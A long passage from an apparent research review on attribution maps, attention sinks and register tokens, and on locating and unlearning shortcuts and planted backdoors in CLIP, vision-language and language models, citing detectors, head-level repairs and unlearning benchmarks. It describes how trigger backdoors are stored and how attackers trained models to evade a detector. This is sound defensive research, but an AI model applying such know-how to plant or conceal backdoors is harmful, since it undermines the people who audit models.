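Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on six pruning methods, which speed up a model by discarding image tokens with low attention. With one of them, FastV, the model kept 128 image tokens and averaged 59.6 on ten benchmarks, compared with 63.1 without pruning. The correction raised FastV's average to 62.5, and its score on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, from 72.0 to 83.1. Average scores for the other five methods rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

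These results concern attention weights, so they apply most directly to methods that select tokens by attention. CAGUL changes the image tokens that receive the least attention, so in a model with this bias it would tend to choose tokens from the top of the picture. Gradient-weighted scores should be less vulnerable. Chefer and colleagues' rule, for example, gives a padding token a low score if its content has little effect on the answer, however much attention the token gets.

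The correction treats the average trend as pure bias, although the lower part of a photograph may contain more useful objects. Comparing a token with others at the same position still makes sense for finding a trigger. If a trigger at the bottom receives an attention weight of 0.009 where 0.003 is normal, and a patch at the top receives 0.002 where 0.001 is normal, the trigger gets three times the usual attention for its position and the patch gets twice. But if the average comes from data where most images have the trigger in the same place, the correction could hide it.

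Padding is an example of an attention sink, a token that attracts strong attention without carrying much relevant information. The best-known example is the token at the start of a text. One common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token has information the head can use.

Ordinary image patches can become sinks too. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that some image tokens receive high attention even though they are unrelated to the word the model is processing. Their vectors have extremely large values in a few components, the same ones as in the start token's vector, so sinks can be recognised without knowing what the picture shows. A defence such as CleanSight, which removes every image token above an attention threshold, could remove sinks along with the trigger. Its selection would then look less precise,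 but the defence would not necessarily be less effective.

### Patches that store information about the whole image

Even without sinks, the vector at a patch's position may contain little information about that patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that large, well-trained vision transformers use some patch tokens to store information about the whole image. These tokens have vectors with unusually high norms, or lengths. When the researchers classified each image using a single token, high-norm tokens gave much higher accuracy than ordinary ones. However, the high-norm tokens had lost information about their own part of the image.

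High-norm tokens tend to appear in uniform background areas, where overwriting the original content loses little information. An attribution map for the encoder's output could therefore highlight an empty patch of sky because the model stored information about a dog there. The score would correctly identify the vector that the model used but mislead readers about where its information came from. If the model stored information about a backdoor trigger in the corner of the image in that same patch, unlearning that selected the patch would train on pixels unrelated to the backdoor.

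One remedy is to add empty tokens, called registers, for the model to use as storage. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that a small set of neurons creates the high-norm tokens, and that researchers can add registers to an existing model without retraining. Adding them reduced the artifacts in vision-language models and improved the match between the models' text and the relevant image regions.

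Registers make maps cleaner, but they don't guarantee that information can be traced to its source. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that if a model takes global information from registers instead of patches, that information can become harder to locate in the image. An attribution method that ignores registers could miss the trigger's influence, and one that includes them could give a high score to a token with no position in the image.

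Detecting high-norm tokens also involves a threshold. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines them as the top 2% of each model's tokens by vector length. This cutoff is useful for comparing tokens within a model, but it always labels some as outliers, even if their vectors are only slightly longer than the rest.

### CLIP maps that highlight the background

For CLIP, the simplest map compares each patch's final vector with the caption's vector. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that such maps often highlight the background instead of the object (*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*). They subtracted the average score outside the object from the average score inside it, on a scale from −100 to 100. The result was negative for all five versions of CLIP on all four datasets, ranging from −9.9 to −27.9.

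CLIP's training helps explain this, because it compares captions only with the vector for the whole image and doesn't require each patch's final vector to match a description of that patch. Li and colleagues also found that attention in the last layer often links patches from different objects or from an object and its background, so an object's patch can take on content from the background and vice versa. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) had reported the same reversal but attributed it to the pooling step that combines the patches into one vector.

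To correct the maps, Li and colleagues developed CLIP Surgery. It computes a second set of patch vectors alongside the model's normal calculation, using a different form of attention:

$$\operatorname{softmax}(QK^\top)V\;\;\rightarrow\;\;\operatorname{softmax}(VV^\top)V$$

In ordinary attention, the queries $Q$ and keys $K$ determine how much each token draws on the others, and the values $V$ are what it receives. CLIP Surgery replaces the queries and keys with the values, so each patch draws mostly on patches with similar content. It also leaves out the MLPs in the second calculation. On one dataset, these changes raised the difference between object and background scores from −16.7 to 31.2.

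Some highlighted spots remained, and similar ones appeared even with an empty caption. Li and colleagues concluded that the spots came from features that many categories share. Subtracting a weighted average over the categories raised the difference to 34.3. This resembles explaining "banana" minus "dog" instead of "banana" alone. In both cases, the map depends on which alternatives the user includes.

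The rule of Chefer and colleagues favoured the object only weakly, with differences for ViT-B/16 of 4.0 to 8.0 on the four datasets, compared with 34.3 to 41.6 for CLIP Surgery. A larger difference is not necessarily better for finding shortcuts, because if CLIP recognises a waterbird by the water, a correct map should highlight the water. CLIP Surgery also changes the calculation it is supposed to explain, so its map may show where the object is without showing what the original model used.

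Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, tried to stay closer to the evidence behind the similarity score. Their method scores patch $i$ as

$$H_i=\Big[\lambda_i\sum_c w_c v_{ic}\Big]^+$$

where $v_{ic}$ is component $c$ of the patch's value vector and $w_c$ is the gradient of the similarity score with respect to the same component of the class token's attention output. If $\lambda_i$ were the ordinary attention weight, this would be close to the last-layer version of Chefer and colleagues' rule.

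Grad-ECLIP replaces the ordinary attention weight because attention in CLIP concentrates on very few patches. Suppose three patches match the class token's query with strengths of 10, 8 and 5. Ordinary attention turns these into weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, while Grad-ECLIP rescales the strengths to run from 0 to 1, giving 1, 0.6 and 0. This makes the second patch much more visible, although the model gave it little weight. Grad-ECLIP also runs the attention layer with one head instead of the usual 12, so its map describes a slightly different calculation from the model's.

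Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet. The deletion and insertion columns use classification accuracy. The last column gives the share of images in which the highest-scoring point was on the object.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highest point on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 14% |
| Chefer and colleagues' rule | 0.336 | 0.361 | 47% |
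| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 58% |
| Grad-ECLIP with equal patch weights | 0.254 | 0.372 | 84% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89% |

Giving all patches the same weight worked almost as well as the full method. This suggests that the concentrated attention weights were the main problem, and that what replaces them matters less. CLIP Surgery's clearer outlines didn't guarantee better evidence. In a test that matched full captions with images, it did worse than the rule of Chefer and colleagues on both deletion (0.179 against 0.171, where lower is better) and insertion (0.142 against 0.154, where higher is better).

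The choice of layers also affected how well Grad-ECLIP worked. For images, it worked best with only the last layer. Using all 12 lowered the difference between the insertion and deletion scores from 0.033 to −0.147. For captions, the last eight layers worked best, with a difference of 0.030 compared with −0.006 for the last layer alone. Combining layers had worked better in Chefer and colleagues' experiments, but they used a different method and other models.

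These findings are more worrying for UBT's image selection than for its word selection. In the caption tests, where the task was to find the right image, Chefer and colleagues' rule came fairly close to Grad-ECLIP. It scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.115 on insertion, compared with 0.100 and 0.129 for Grad-ECLIP. But Zhao and colleagues didn't plant any cues, so the tests don't show whether Grad-ECLIP would find a trigger more often.

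### Triggers that make all tokens alike

A backdoor can make scores harder to interpret. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied text encoders with triggers in the caption, such as the meaningless word "zzzz". They measured the average cosine similarity between the final vectors of all the tokens in a caption. In CLIP and two related models, this average was consistently higher for captions with a trigger (typically around 0.8) than for ordinary captions.

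Wang and colleagues trace this to attention. In a clean model, most of the attention goes to the start token, but in a backdoored model it moves to the trigger. If every token puts 95% of its weight on the trigger, the tokens' attention outputs are all nearly the same. They prove that this similarity must rise under certain conditions, including that attention is more concentrated in triggered captions than in ordinary ones. Because the proof assumes this concentration, it doesn't explain why backdoor training causes it.

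They used this pattern to build a detector, AMDET, which searches for an input vector that makes the other tokens alike. On 3,600 models, half of them backdoored, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 89.9%. When attackers trained their models to avoid the similarity, AMDET still detected at least 96% of them. The search also found vectors with a similar effect in OpenAI's original CLIP, so finding one doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. To tell the two cases apart, AMDET checks how its search objective changes around each vector. The objective forms a smooth, symmetric bowl in backdoored models and an irregular shape in clean ones.

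Wang and colleagues didn't test attribution, but their findings suggest that triggered captions are a hard case for last-layer scores, which show where the model picked up information rather than where that information originated.

Take a caption with a trigger, the word "man" and the end-of-text token. Suppose that in the first of two layers, the rule of Chefer and colleagues gives both "man" and the end-of-text token a contribution of 0.9 from the trigger and 0.1 from "man". In the last layer, the end-of-text token receives 0.4 from the trigger, 0.4 from "man" and 0.2 from itself. The last layer alone gives the trigger and "man" the same score. Combining both layers gives

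$$\text{trigger}: 0.9+0.4+0.4\times0.9+0.2\times0.9=1.84$$

$$\text{man}: 0.1+0.4\times1.1+0.2\times0.1=0.56$$

The trigger's share is now 77%, because the calculation includes the content it passed to "man" earlier. The last layer would still identify the trigger if the end-of-text token drew on it most strongly there. Wang and colleagues averaged attention over all layers, so their results don't show how often this happens.

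The problem applies to triggers in text, including the text half of TrojVQA. In UBT's main experiments, the trigger is in the image and the caption contains only the target, so there is no reason to expect the caption's words to become alike. Image encoders may have a related problem. Carlini and Terzis found that a trigger patch made the final vectors of unrelated images much more similar, but this doesn't show whether each image's individual tokens also became alike.

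### A single threshold for words and patches

Applying one threshold to text and image tokens would worsen the imbalance between them, even after calibration. Suppose the image should get 25% of the credit and has 176 patches, while the question should get 75% and has 44 words. The average patch then gets 0.14% of the credit and the average word 1.7%. With a threshold of 1%, an average word passes, but a patch needs about seven times the average patch's credit. A small trigger might reach that level, but a whole-image trigger with evenly spread influence would not.

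Ignoring indirect paths would worsen the problem by lowering the image's total further. Lowering the threshold enough to include the trigger could then also include many unrelated words and, in attention-based methods, padding, sinks and patches near the bottom of the picture. GrAInS has a similar problem even without a threshold, because it selects the top 20 from a single ranking of patches and words.

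Separate thresholds for words and patches would keep words from displacing patches among the selected tokens. They wouldn't correct the ranking within each type, so a sink could still outrank a trigger in the image, and a late-layer score could still point to the wrong word in the caption. CLIP needs separate thresholds anyway, because Chefer and colleagues' rule runs separately in each encoder and the two sets of scores have no common scale.

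## Do token scores show where in the network a shortcut is stored?

Token scores cannot show this by themselves, because two networks can give every token the same score and still store the shortcut in different places. Suppose that a model's only input is the strength $z$ of a trigger, and that two hidden units both detect it, so $h_1=h_2=z$. The model's score for "banana" is

$$y=w_1h_1+w_2h_2$$

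Model A has output weights $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, and model B has $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1$. Both compute $y=z$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values and leave-one-out scores depend only on how the output responds to the input, so each method gives the trigger the same score in both models. However, deleting the first hidden unit removes the backdoor from A and has no effect on B.

Finding the units that react to the trigger isn't enough to locate the shortcut either. In model A, the second unit detects the trigger as well as the first does, but it doesn't affect the output. Changing $w_2$ from 0 to −1 repairs the model without changing the first unit, because then $y=h_1-h_2=0$. The link from the first unit to "banana" is still there, but the second unit cancels it. The trigger now has a token score of zero, just as it would if the link were gone. A score of zero after unlearning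 therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the association.

Relevance propagation partly avoids the problem because it passes relevance back through the model's weights. It gives all the relevance to the first hidden unit in model A and to the second in model B. But its last step adds up the relevance that reaches each input, so the trigger gets a score of 1 in both models. Finding where the shortcut is stored therefore requires reading the relevance at the hidden units, before that step. In larger networks, the method's token scores can differ between two such models, but the difference doesn't show which component caused it.

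The rule of Chefer and colleagues averages over heads, so its scores don't show which head carried the trigger's contribution. If one of two heads carries a contribution of 0.6 and the other carries none, the average is 0.3 whichever head it was. Software could save each head's values before averaging, with almost no overhead. These values would show which heads pass on the trigger's signal, though an earlier layer may have produced it.

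### Splitting CLIP's image vector into parts

In CLIP's transformer versions, each layer adds its result to the vectors it receives, so the final image vector is a sum of everything the layers added. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to calculate how much each patch, head and MLP contributes. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the image vector is

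$$f_V(x)=Pz_0+\sum_l P\,m_l+\sum_{l,h,i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_0$ is the class token's starting vector, $m_l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds to the class token, and $P$ projects the result into the space that images and captions share. The term $c_{i,l,h}$ is the contribution of token $i$ through head $h$ of layer $l$. It depends on the attention weight $\alpha$ from the class token to token $i$, on the token's vector $z$ as it enters the layer, and on the head's weights $W$.

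The dot product of $c_{i,l,h}$ and a caption's vector is the contribution of token $i$ and head $h$ in layer $l$ to the similarity with the caption. The table uses made-up numbers to show these contributions for the caption "banana" in two models with two heads each.

| Model and head | Trigger patch | Dog patch | Total for the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, head 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Model A, head 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
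| Model B, head 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model B, head 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The two models have the same token scores (the column totals), 0.5 for the trigger and 0.2 for the dog, but their head totals (the row totals) are reversed. Column totals don't determine row totals, so a heat map of the patches can't show the head totals, even when every number in it is right.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which layers matter by replacing a component's contribution with its average over many images, which removes whatever it adds about a particular image. Doing this to all the MLPs at once lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 70.22% to 67.04% for ViT-B/16, and by less than 2 points for two larger models. Doing it to all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but including those four reduced accuracy drastically.

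These are only direct effects. If an early head copies the trigger's signal to the dog's position and a late head reads it there, the calculation attributes the effect to the late head and the dog patch. Both could be relaying an association stored earlier in the model. The MLPs may also have important effects that reach the output through later attention layers.

### Which components do backdoors change?

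*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* uses the same kind of decomposition to compare the components' contributions for images with triggers. Patch triggers mainly affect attention heads in the last layer, while whole-image triggers mainly affect MLPs spread over several late layers. Some heads in the last layer keep their original roles, such as responding to colour or location.

The result for whole-image triggers is surprising because MLPs contribute little directly in a clean CLIP model. A search that covers only attention heads could therefore miss this type of backdoor.

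In *C² Attack* (another version of *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion*), Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for the result on patch triggers. They fine-tuned classifiers based on CLIP ViT-L/14 with and without a BadNet backdoor, and listed the five concepts that best described each of four late heads. In the clean model, adding the trigger to the images left at least four of the five concepts unchanged in every head. The table shows how many were unchanged in the backdoored model.

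| Layer (24 in total) | Head | Concepts unchanged by the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 21st | 15 | 0 of 5 |
| 23rd | 8 | 1 of 5 |
| 24th | 1 | 0 of 5 |
| 24th | 6 | 5 of 5 |

One of the two heads in the last layer was unaffected, while a head three layers earlier changed completely. The table covers only four heads, too few to show where most of the changes are, but it suggests that they aren't confined to the last layer.

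*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* also describes three defences that work while the model is in use: detecting affected heads, repairing their outputs, and rejecting images that affect too many heads. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers in language models make attention heads unusually similar to one another, and that fine-tuning the suspicious heads greatly reduces attack success. Neither approach requires knowing which token is the trigger.

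A changed head is only a candidate for where the shortcut is stored. Xiang and colleagues located the banana backdoor in the image encoder by swapping whole encoders between a clean and a poisoned model, and the same test could work for single heads. If copying a head's weights from the clean model into the poisoned one stops the attack, the attack depends on the poisoned version of that head. If copying the poisoned weights into the clean model creates the backdoor, the changes in that head are enough to cause it. Both tests work best when the two models started from the same weights, because otherwise a copied head may not work with the rest of the network.

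### Heads that carry natural shortcuts

For natural shortcuts, researchers have also corrected the heads they found. Gandelsman and colleagues searched for short descriptions that capture most of the variation in each head's output. One head's best descriptions all named places, such as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea", and another's named colours. They then used the descriptions to pick out by hand the heads that specialise in locations, and replaced those heads' contributions with averages.

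They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images with matching and conflicting backgrounds. The table shows percent accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five attempts and reported the best result.

| Model | Unchanged | Location heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
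| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

For ViT-L/14, choosing the right heads clearly mattered. For ViT-B/16, the best of five random choices achieved more than half of the improvement, so a rise in accuracy after removing some heads is weak evidence that they carried the shortcut, although using the best of five makes the control harder to beat.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, replaced the manual step with a comparison of right and wrong answers. They took images in which the background conflicts with the bird and calculated each head's share of the contributions to the decision, separately for images that CLIP misclassified and images that it got right. The score for carrying the shortcut is

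$$V_S=\big[V_{\text{wrong}}-V_{\text{right}}\big]^+$$

The idea is that CLIP goes wrong on such images when the heads that respond to the background outweigh those that respond to the bird. Reversing the subtraction finds the heads that respond to the bird. The researchers keep only heads whose score exceeds a threshold, because many small differences are noise.

Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, replaces the output of the background heads with an average. It also strengthens the bird heads, using a language model's descriptions of how waterbirds and landbirds differ. The next table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of two other methods. One of these, Ortho-Cali, corrects the caption vectors without locating any heads. The starting values differ from those of Gandelsman and colleagues even though the models are the same sizes.

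| Model | Unchanged | Gandelsman and colleagues | Ortho-Cali | Locate-Then-Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 68.1 | 73.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5 | 61.8 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 18.1 | 71.3 |

Correcting the captions worked almost as well as finding the heads for ViT-L/14 but failed badly for ViT-H/14. Locate-Then-Correct did poorly when Yeo and colleagues applied it to random heads, so the choice of heads mattered. However, strengthening the bird heads helped substantially more than switching off the background heads, so much of the improvement came from adding evidence for the right answer while the shortcut stayed in place.

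The method also reduced a gender shortcut. For the ten occupations in which ViT-B/16's accuracy differed most between pictures of men and women, it lowered the average gap from 74 to 10 percentage points. But accuracy on photographs of animals in unusual surroundings rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, possibly because the background isn't the main problem there. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* found that greying out the background barely changed such gaps in two CLIP models.

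Yeo and colleagues then asked whether the heads they had found represent the background itself or its link to the bird. When they repeated the search with the background as the correct answer, a different head was most important. Removing the newly found heads made CLIP much worse at recognising backgrounds, whereas removing the original ones did far less damage. Removing the original heads also had little effect when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". Yeo and colleagues conclude that the original heads connect the background with the type of bird.

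The connection is the better target for a repair, because a model should still be able to recognise water. A token map can't distinguish between the two sets of heads, because the water patches get a high score if either set uses them. In Yeo and colleagues' maps, the connecting heads drew on both the bird and its background. For gender, the two sets of heads were identical, so removing the shortcut there could also remove legitimate gender information.

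### Does the location predict where a repair will work?

It seems natural to change something a model has stored by finding where it is stored and editing the model there. Most controlled tests of this idea concern facts in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested it on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

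They located the facts with causal tracing. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original values in a few neighbouring layers, leaving the noise in the input, and measure how much of the probability returns:

$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

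If the probability of "Seattle" rose to 0.5, the effect would be 0.54. A large effect means the restored layers carry information about the fact.

Next, they used an editing method called ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix, to make the model give a false answer. They measured an edit's success as the increase in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. If tracing had found the right place, edits should have worked best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

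ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every layer tested except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and datasets. They also designed a task closely matched to causal tracing, in which the edit has to restore the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing did predict success on that task, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

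Models A and B suggest why location can matter so little. An edit can override an association by adding something elsewhere in the network, as when the second unit cancels the first. The edited component only has to be able to influence the answer.

Unlearning has a different aim, which is to remove the old association, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* about methods that restrict training to selected parameters. Their controlled experiments contradicted the assumption that changing the parameters linked to some knowledge is what removes it.

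In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that how well an edit works depends on how the components to edit are chosen. They edited facts about athletes and other subjects in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Edits to the MLP layers that look up a fact about the subject were more robust than edits to components chosen by their effect on the output, which was measured with causal tracing and a faster approximation. Edits chosen by output effect were often no better than updating the whole model.

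Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers for athletes by training simple classifiers to predict the sport from the model's internal vectors, then picking the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They retrained the edited models on half of the changed facts and tested whether the other half came back. Edits in the lookup layers resisted this better than edits chosen by output-based methods, and also held up better on multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues suggest output-based methods favour components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, so editing those components leaves the fact in the model, where other routes can reach it.

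Token scores probably share causal tracing's weakness, since they also start from the output. If someone extended them to heads and layers, the highest scores might go to the components that turn the trigger's signal into "banana". Editing those components would leave the ones that recognise the trigger unchanged.

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) offers another counterexample. Its method selects the parameters that are critical for a set of training examples and fine-tunes only those parameters on the data the model should keep. This gave a better balance between unlearning and accuracy than earlier methods. Choosing which parameters to change can evidently help, but such comparisons don't show that the chosen parameters stored the unwanted information.

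### Tests with a known storage location

To test whether token scores show where a shortcut is stored, researchers need to know the correct location from something other than attribution. If they judge one attribution method by whether it links a fact to the same weights as another, they learn only how far the two methods agree. If both rely on gradients, they may agree because they make the same mistakes. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call such a test circular and avoid it by choosing where a fact will be stored before the model learns it.

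The researchers took profiles of 1,200 fictional people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, from an existing collection and divided them into six groups. In most of the network, they assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap between groups. They then trained two existing language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Training on ordinary text could change any weight, but training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. The researchers planned to later remove the information about three of the groups from the models and keep the information about the other three.

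To measure whether unlearning changes the right weights, Boglioni and colleagues give each weight $i$ a score $s_i$, for example for how much it changed. They then calculate the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random weight from the groups to forget scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s_{\text{inside}}>s_{\text{outside}}\big)$$

A perfect method gets 1, and one that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the weights and used the most favourable one for each method.

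When the 1B model had to forget email addresses, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while an oracle that changed only the correct weights scored 0.915. SimNPO suppressed the addresses nearly as well as the oracle but did more damage to the model's general abilities. The oracle's score may be below 1 because some of the correct weights hardly changed.

Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about other people, and counted how many of 100 supposedly forgotten people had their details leak at least once in 200 attempts. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO leaked more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which first try to locate the information, leaked many. However, SimNPO was as robust as the oracle for numerical details, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model.

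In the models with two hidden units, ordinary unlearning can succeed without singling out the weight that stores the association. Suppose that training changes only the output weights. Both units respond equally to the trigger, so the gradients for $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the same, and gradient ascent lowers both weights by the same amount. It stops when $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=-0.5$ in model A, and when $w_1=-0.5$ and $w_2=0.5$ in model B. The output is then zero in both models, and the change is the same whichever weight stored the association. Half of the backdoor has been removed and the other half cancelled, so later training that disturbs the cancelling weight would bring some of it back.

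LACUNA scatters the target weights at random, an unusual design that makes the existing methods look worse. Every large component contains about the same share of these weights, so AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which select whole layers or modules, could not raise their scores by selecting different ones. They would have to change the right weights within each module, which they didn't do either. SimNPO isn't limited to selecting whole layers or modules, so its low score is more informative. However, the oracle and SimNPO also use different training objectives, so location isn't the only difference between them.

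Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such limited places. Their results show that knowing a memory's location can help when it has one, and that good behaviour after unlearning doesn't prove that a method found that location.

### The best place to intervene

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested whether the place where a fact is stored is the best place to change. They injected 36 artificial facts through known sets of parameters. A localization score identified the correct set with an AUC of 0.981, but the set that stored a fact was the better one to update in only 17 of the 36 cases, which is about chance. Updating the model through LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, was better in 35 cases. LoRA's advantage may partly reflect how well it works in general,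 but the results show that near-perfect localization can be useless for choosing between two interventions.

The best place also depended on the unlearning method, whereas a storage location should not. In a different experiment, Qian and colleagues selected equally large sets of parameters for SimNPO and for NPO, the closely related method on which it builds. The number of parameters in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, was about 0.143, so two sets of 100 would share only 25.

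Their own method therefore scores each group $g$ of parameters by what would happen if unlearning changed only that group:

$$s(g)=\frac{e_F-\max(e_R,\,e_P,\,0)}{|e_N|+\epsilon}$$

Here $e_F$ is the predicted progress in forgetting, $e_R$ is the predicted damage to knowledge the model should keep, and $e_P$ is the predicted damage to other protected behaviour. The denominator contains the predicted effect on neutral text, $e_N$, and a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. All four effects come from gradients. Suppose one group has predicted progress of 0.8 and damage of 0.6, another has 0.5 and 0.1, and both have a neutral effect of 0.1. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the first group scores 2 and the second scores 4, although the first contributes more to forgetting.

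On LACUNA, a version of this method that can revise its selection during training had a higher average result than the chosen competitors in all six comparisons using the NPO and SimNPO objectives. With gradient difference, a simpler objective, results varied by type of personal detail, and several competing selections did better.

These findings may be compatible with LACUNA's. Qian and colleagues measure how much a repair makes the model forget and how much else the model loses, whereas the oracle's clearest advantage over SimNPO in LACUNA was that fewer addresses came back after more training. Changes in many parts of a network can suppress an association, but removing it durably may require changing the weights that store it.

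### When a shortcut shares components with useful knowledge

Even when a shortcut has been located correctly, removing it may damage other abilities that depend on the same components. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They varied how separate knowledge of biology was from other knowledge by applying a procedure for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. During those steps, articles on biology could change only the parameters of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer, and the researchers switched these parameters off for a sample of the other articles.

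They then used three standard methods to make all six models unlearn biology, and compared the damage to other knowledge once the models had lost the same amount of biology. With two of the methods, the most separated models had about a quarter as much damage as the ordinary model. With the third, the ordinary model had about 1.3 times as much damage as the most separated models, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

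Wybitul and colleagues point out that their training procedure may have changed more than the degree of entanglement. It also concentrated biology knowledge in known parameters, so some of the benefit could come from more compact storage. However, the unlearning methods had no information about those parameters, so they couldn't deliberately target them.

This matters more for natural shortcuts than for planted ones. The features that detect water also help a model describe a lake, whereas a banana patch has no other use, so a model could in principle lose its response to the patch without losing anything else. However, a backdoor can also share components with normal abilities. If training planted it in heads that the model uses for other tasks, switching them off would remove those abilities along with the backdoor.

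### How far does this apply to vision-language models?

Apart from the work on CLIP's heads, most of the evidence on whether location predicts a good repair concerns knowledge in text models. A fact about a person can come up in many differently worded questions, and a model may reach it by several routes. A patch backdoor links one visual pattern to one answer, so it may be more compact, as the changes in CLIP's late attention heads suggest, and easier to locate. The same can't be assumed for whole-image triggers, which affect MLPs in several layers, or for natural shortcuts learned from millions of ordinary pictures.

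The argument that a model can suppress an association without losing it doesn't depend on the type of data, so it also applies to UBT. UBT uses token scores to choose words but doesn't restrict which of CLIP's weights change. Leaving "a photo of a" out of a caption changes the gradient, but the gradient can still reach every layer of both encoders. UBT's very low attack success rates could therefore come from removing the association, cancelling it, or both.

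A test like LACUNA's could help distinguish them. After unlearning the banana backdoor, researchers could fine-tune CLIP on a few pairs with a different trigger and a different target, then check whether the old patch works again. They would need to give the same training to a model that never had the banana backdoor, in case the new attack makes CLIP respond to patches in general.

LACUNA's method of planting information could also provide the missing ground truth for token scores. Researchers could train CLIP on the poisoned pairs while allowing those pairs to change only a few chosen heads, and confirm that the attack works. They could then apply the rule of Chefer and colleagues separately to each head. If the chosen heads ranked highest for triggered images but not in a clean model, the scores would help locate where a backdoor is stored. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment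 with the backdoor in other heads, since late heads may score highly wherever the backdoor is.

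## Can shortcuts be removed without token scores?

UBT works almost as well without its word scores, and several other methods don't compute token scores. They identify a shortcut from controlled images, word counts, unusual training pairs or a change in the model's weights. Each needs other information about the shortcut instead.

### Separating the object from its background

A model that has often seen boats on water may report a boat in a picture of empty water. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* tackles such shortcuts with a method called PURGE. It builds a retain set of images that support the right reason for an answer and a forget set that exposes the wrong one. There are three versions:

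| Version | Basis for sorting | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE-D | Object masks | Objects without their background | Backgrounds without the object |
| PURGE-H | Annotations and the model's answers, including answers about copies with the object painted out | Correct answers | False alarms and missed objects |
| PURGE-M | Detected cues | Object without the cue (boat, no water) | Cue without the object (water, no boat) |

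PURGE-M comes closest to searching for an unknown shortcut. For each object, GPT-4 suggests nine cues, which are things that often appear with the object, and a detector scores every image for each cue. PURGE-M then compares the model's behaviour on images with strong and weak evidence of each cue, and picks the cue with the strongest spurious association.

Training rewards the correct answer $y_r$ on the retain set and penalises the unwanted answer $y_f$ on the forget set, such as "yes" to a question about a boat. The most successful objective overall was negative preference optimisation (NPO):

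$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\log p_\theta(y_r)+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{p_\theta(y_f)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_f)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

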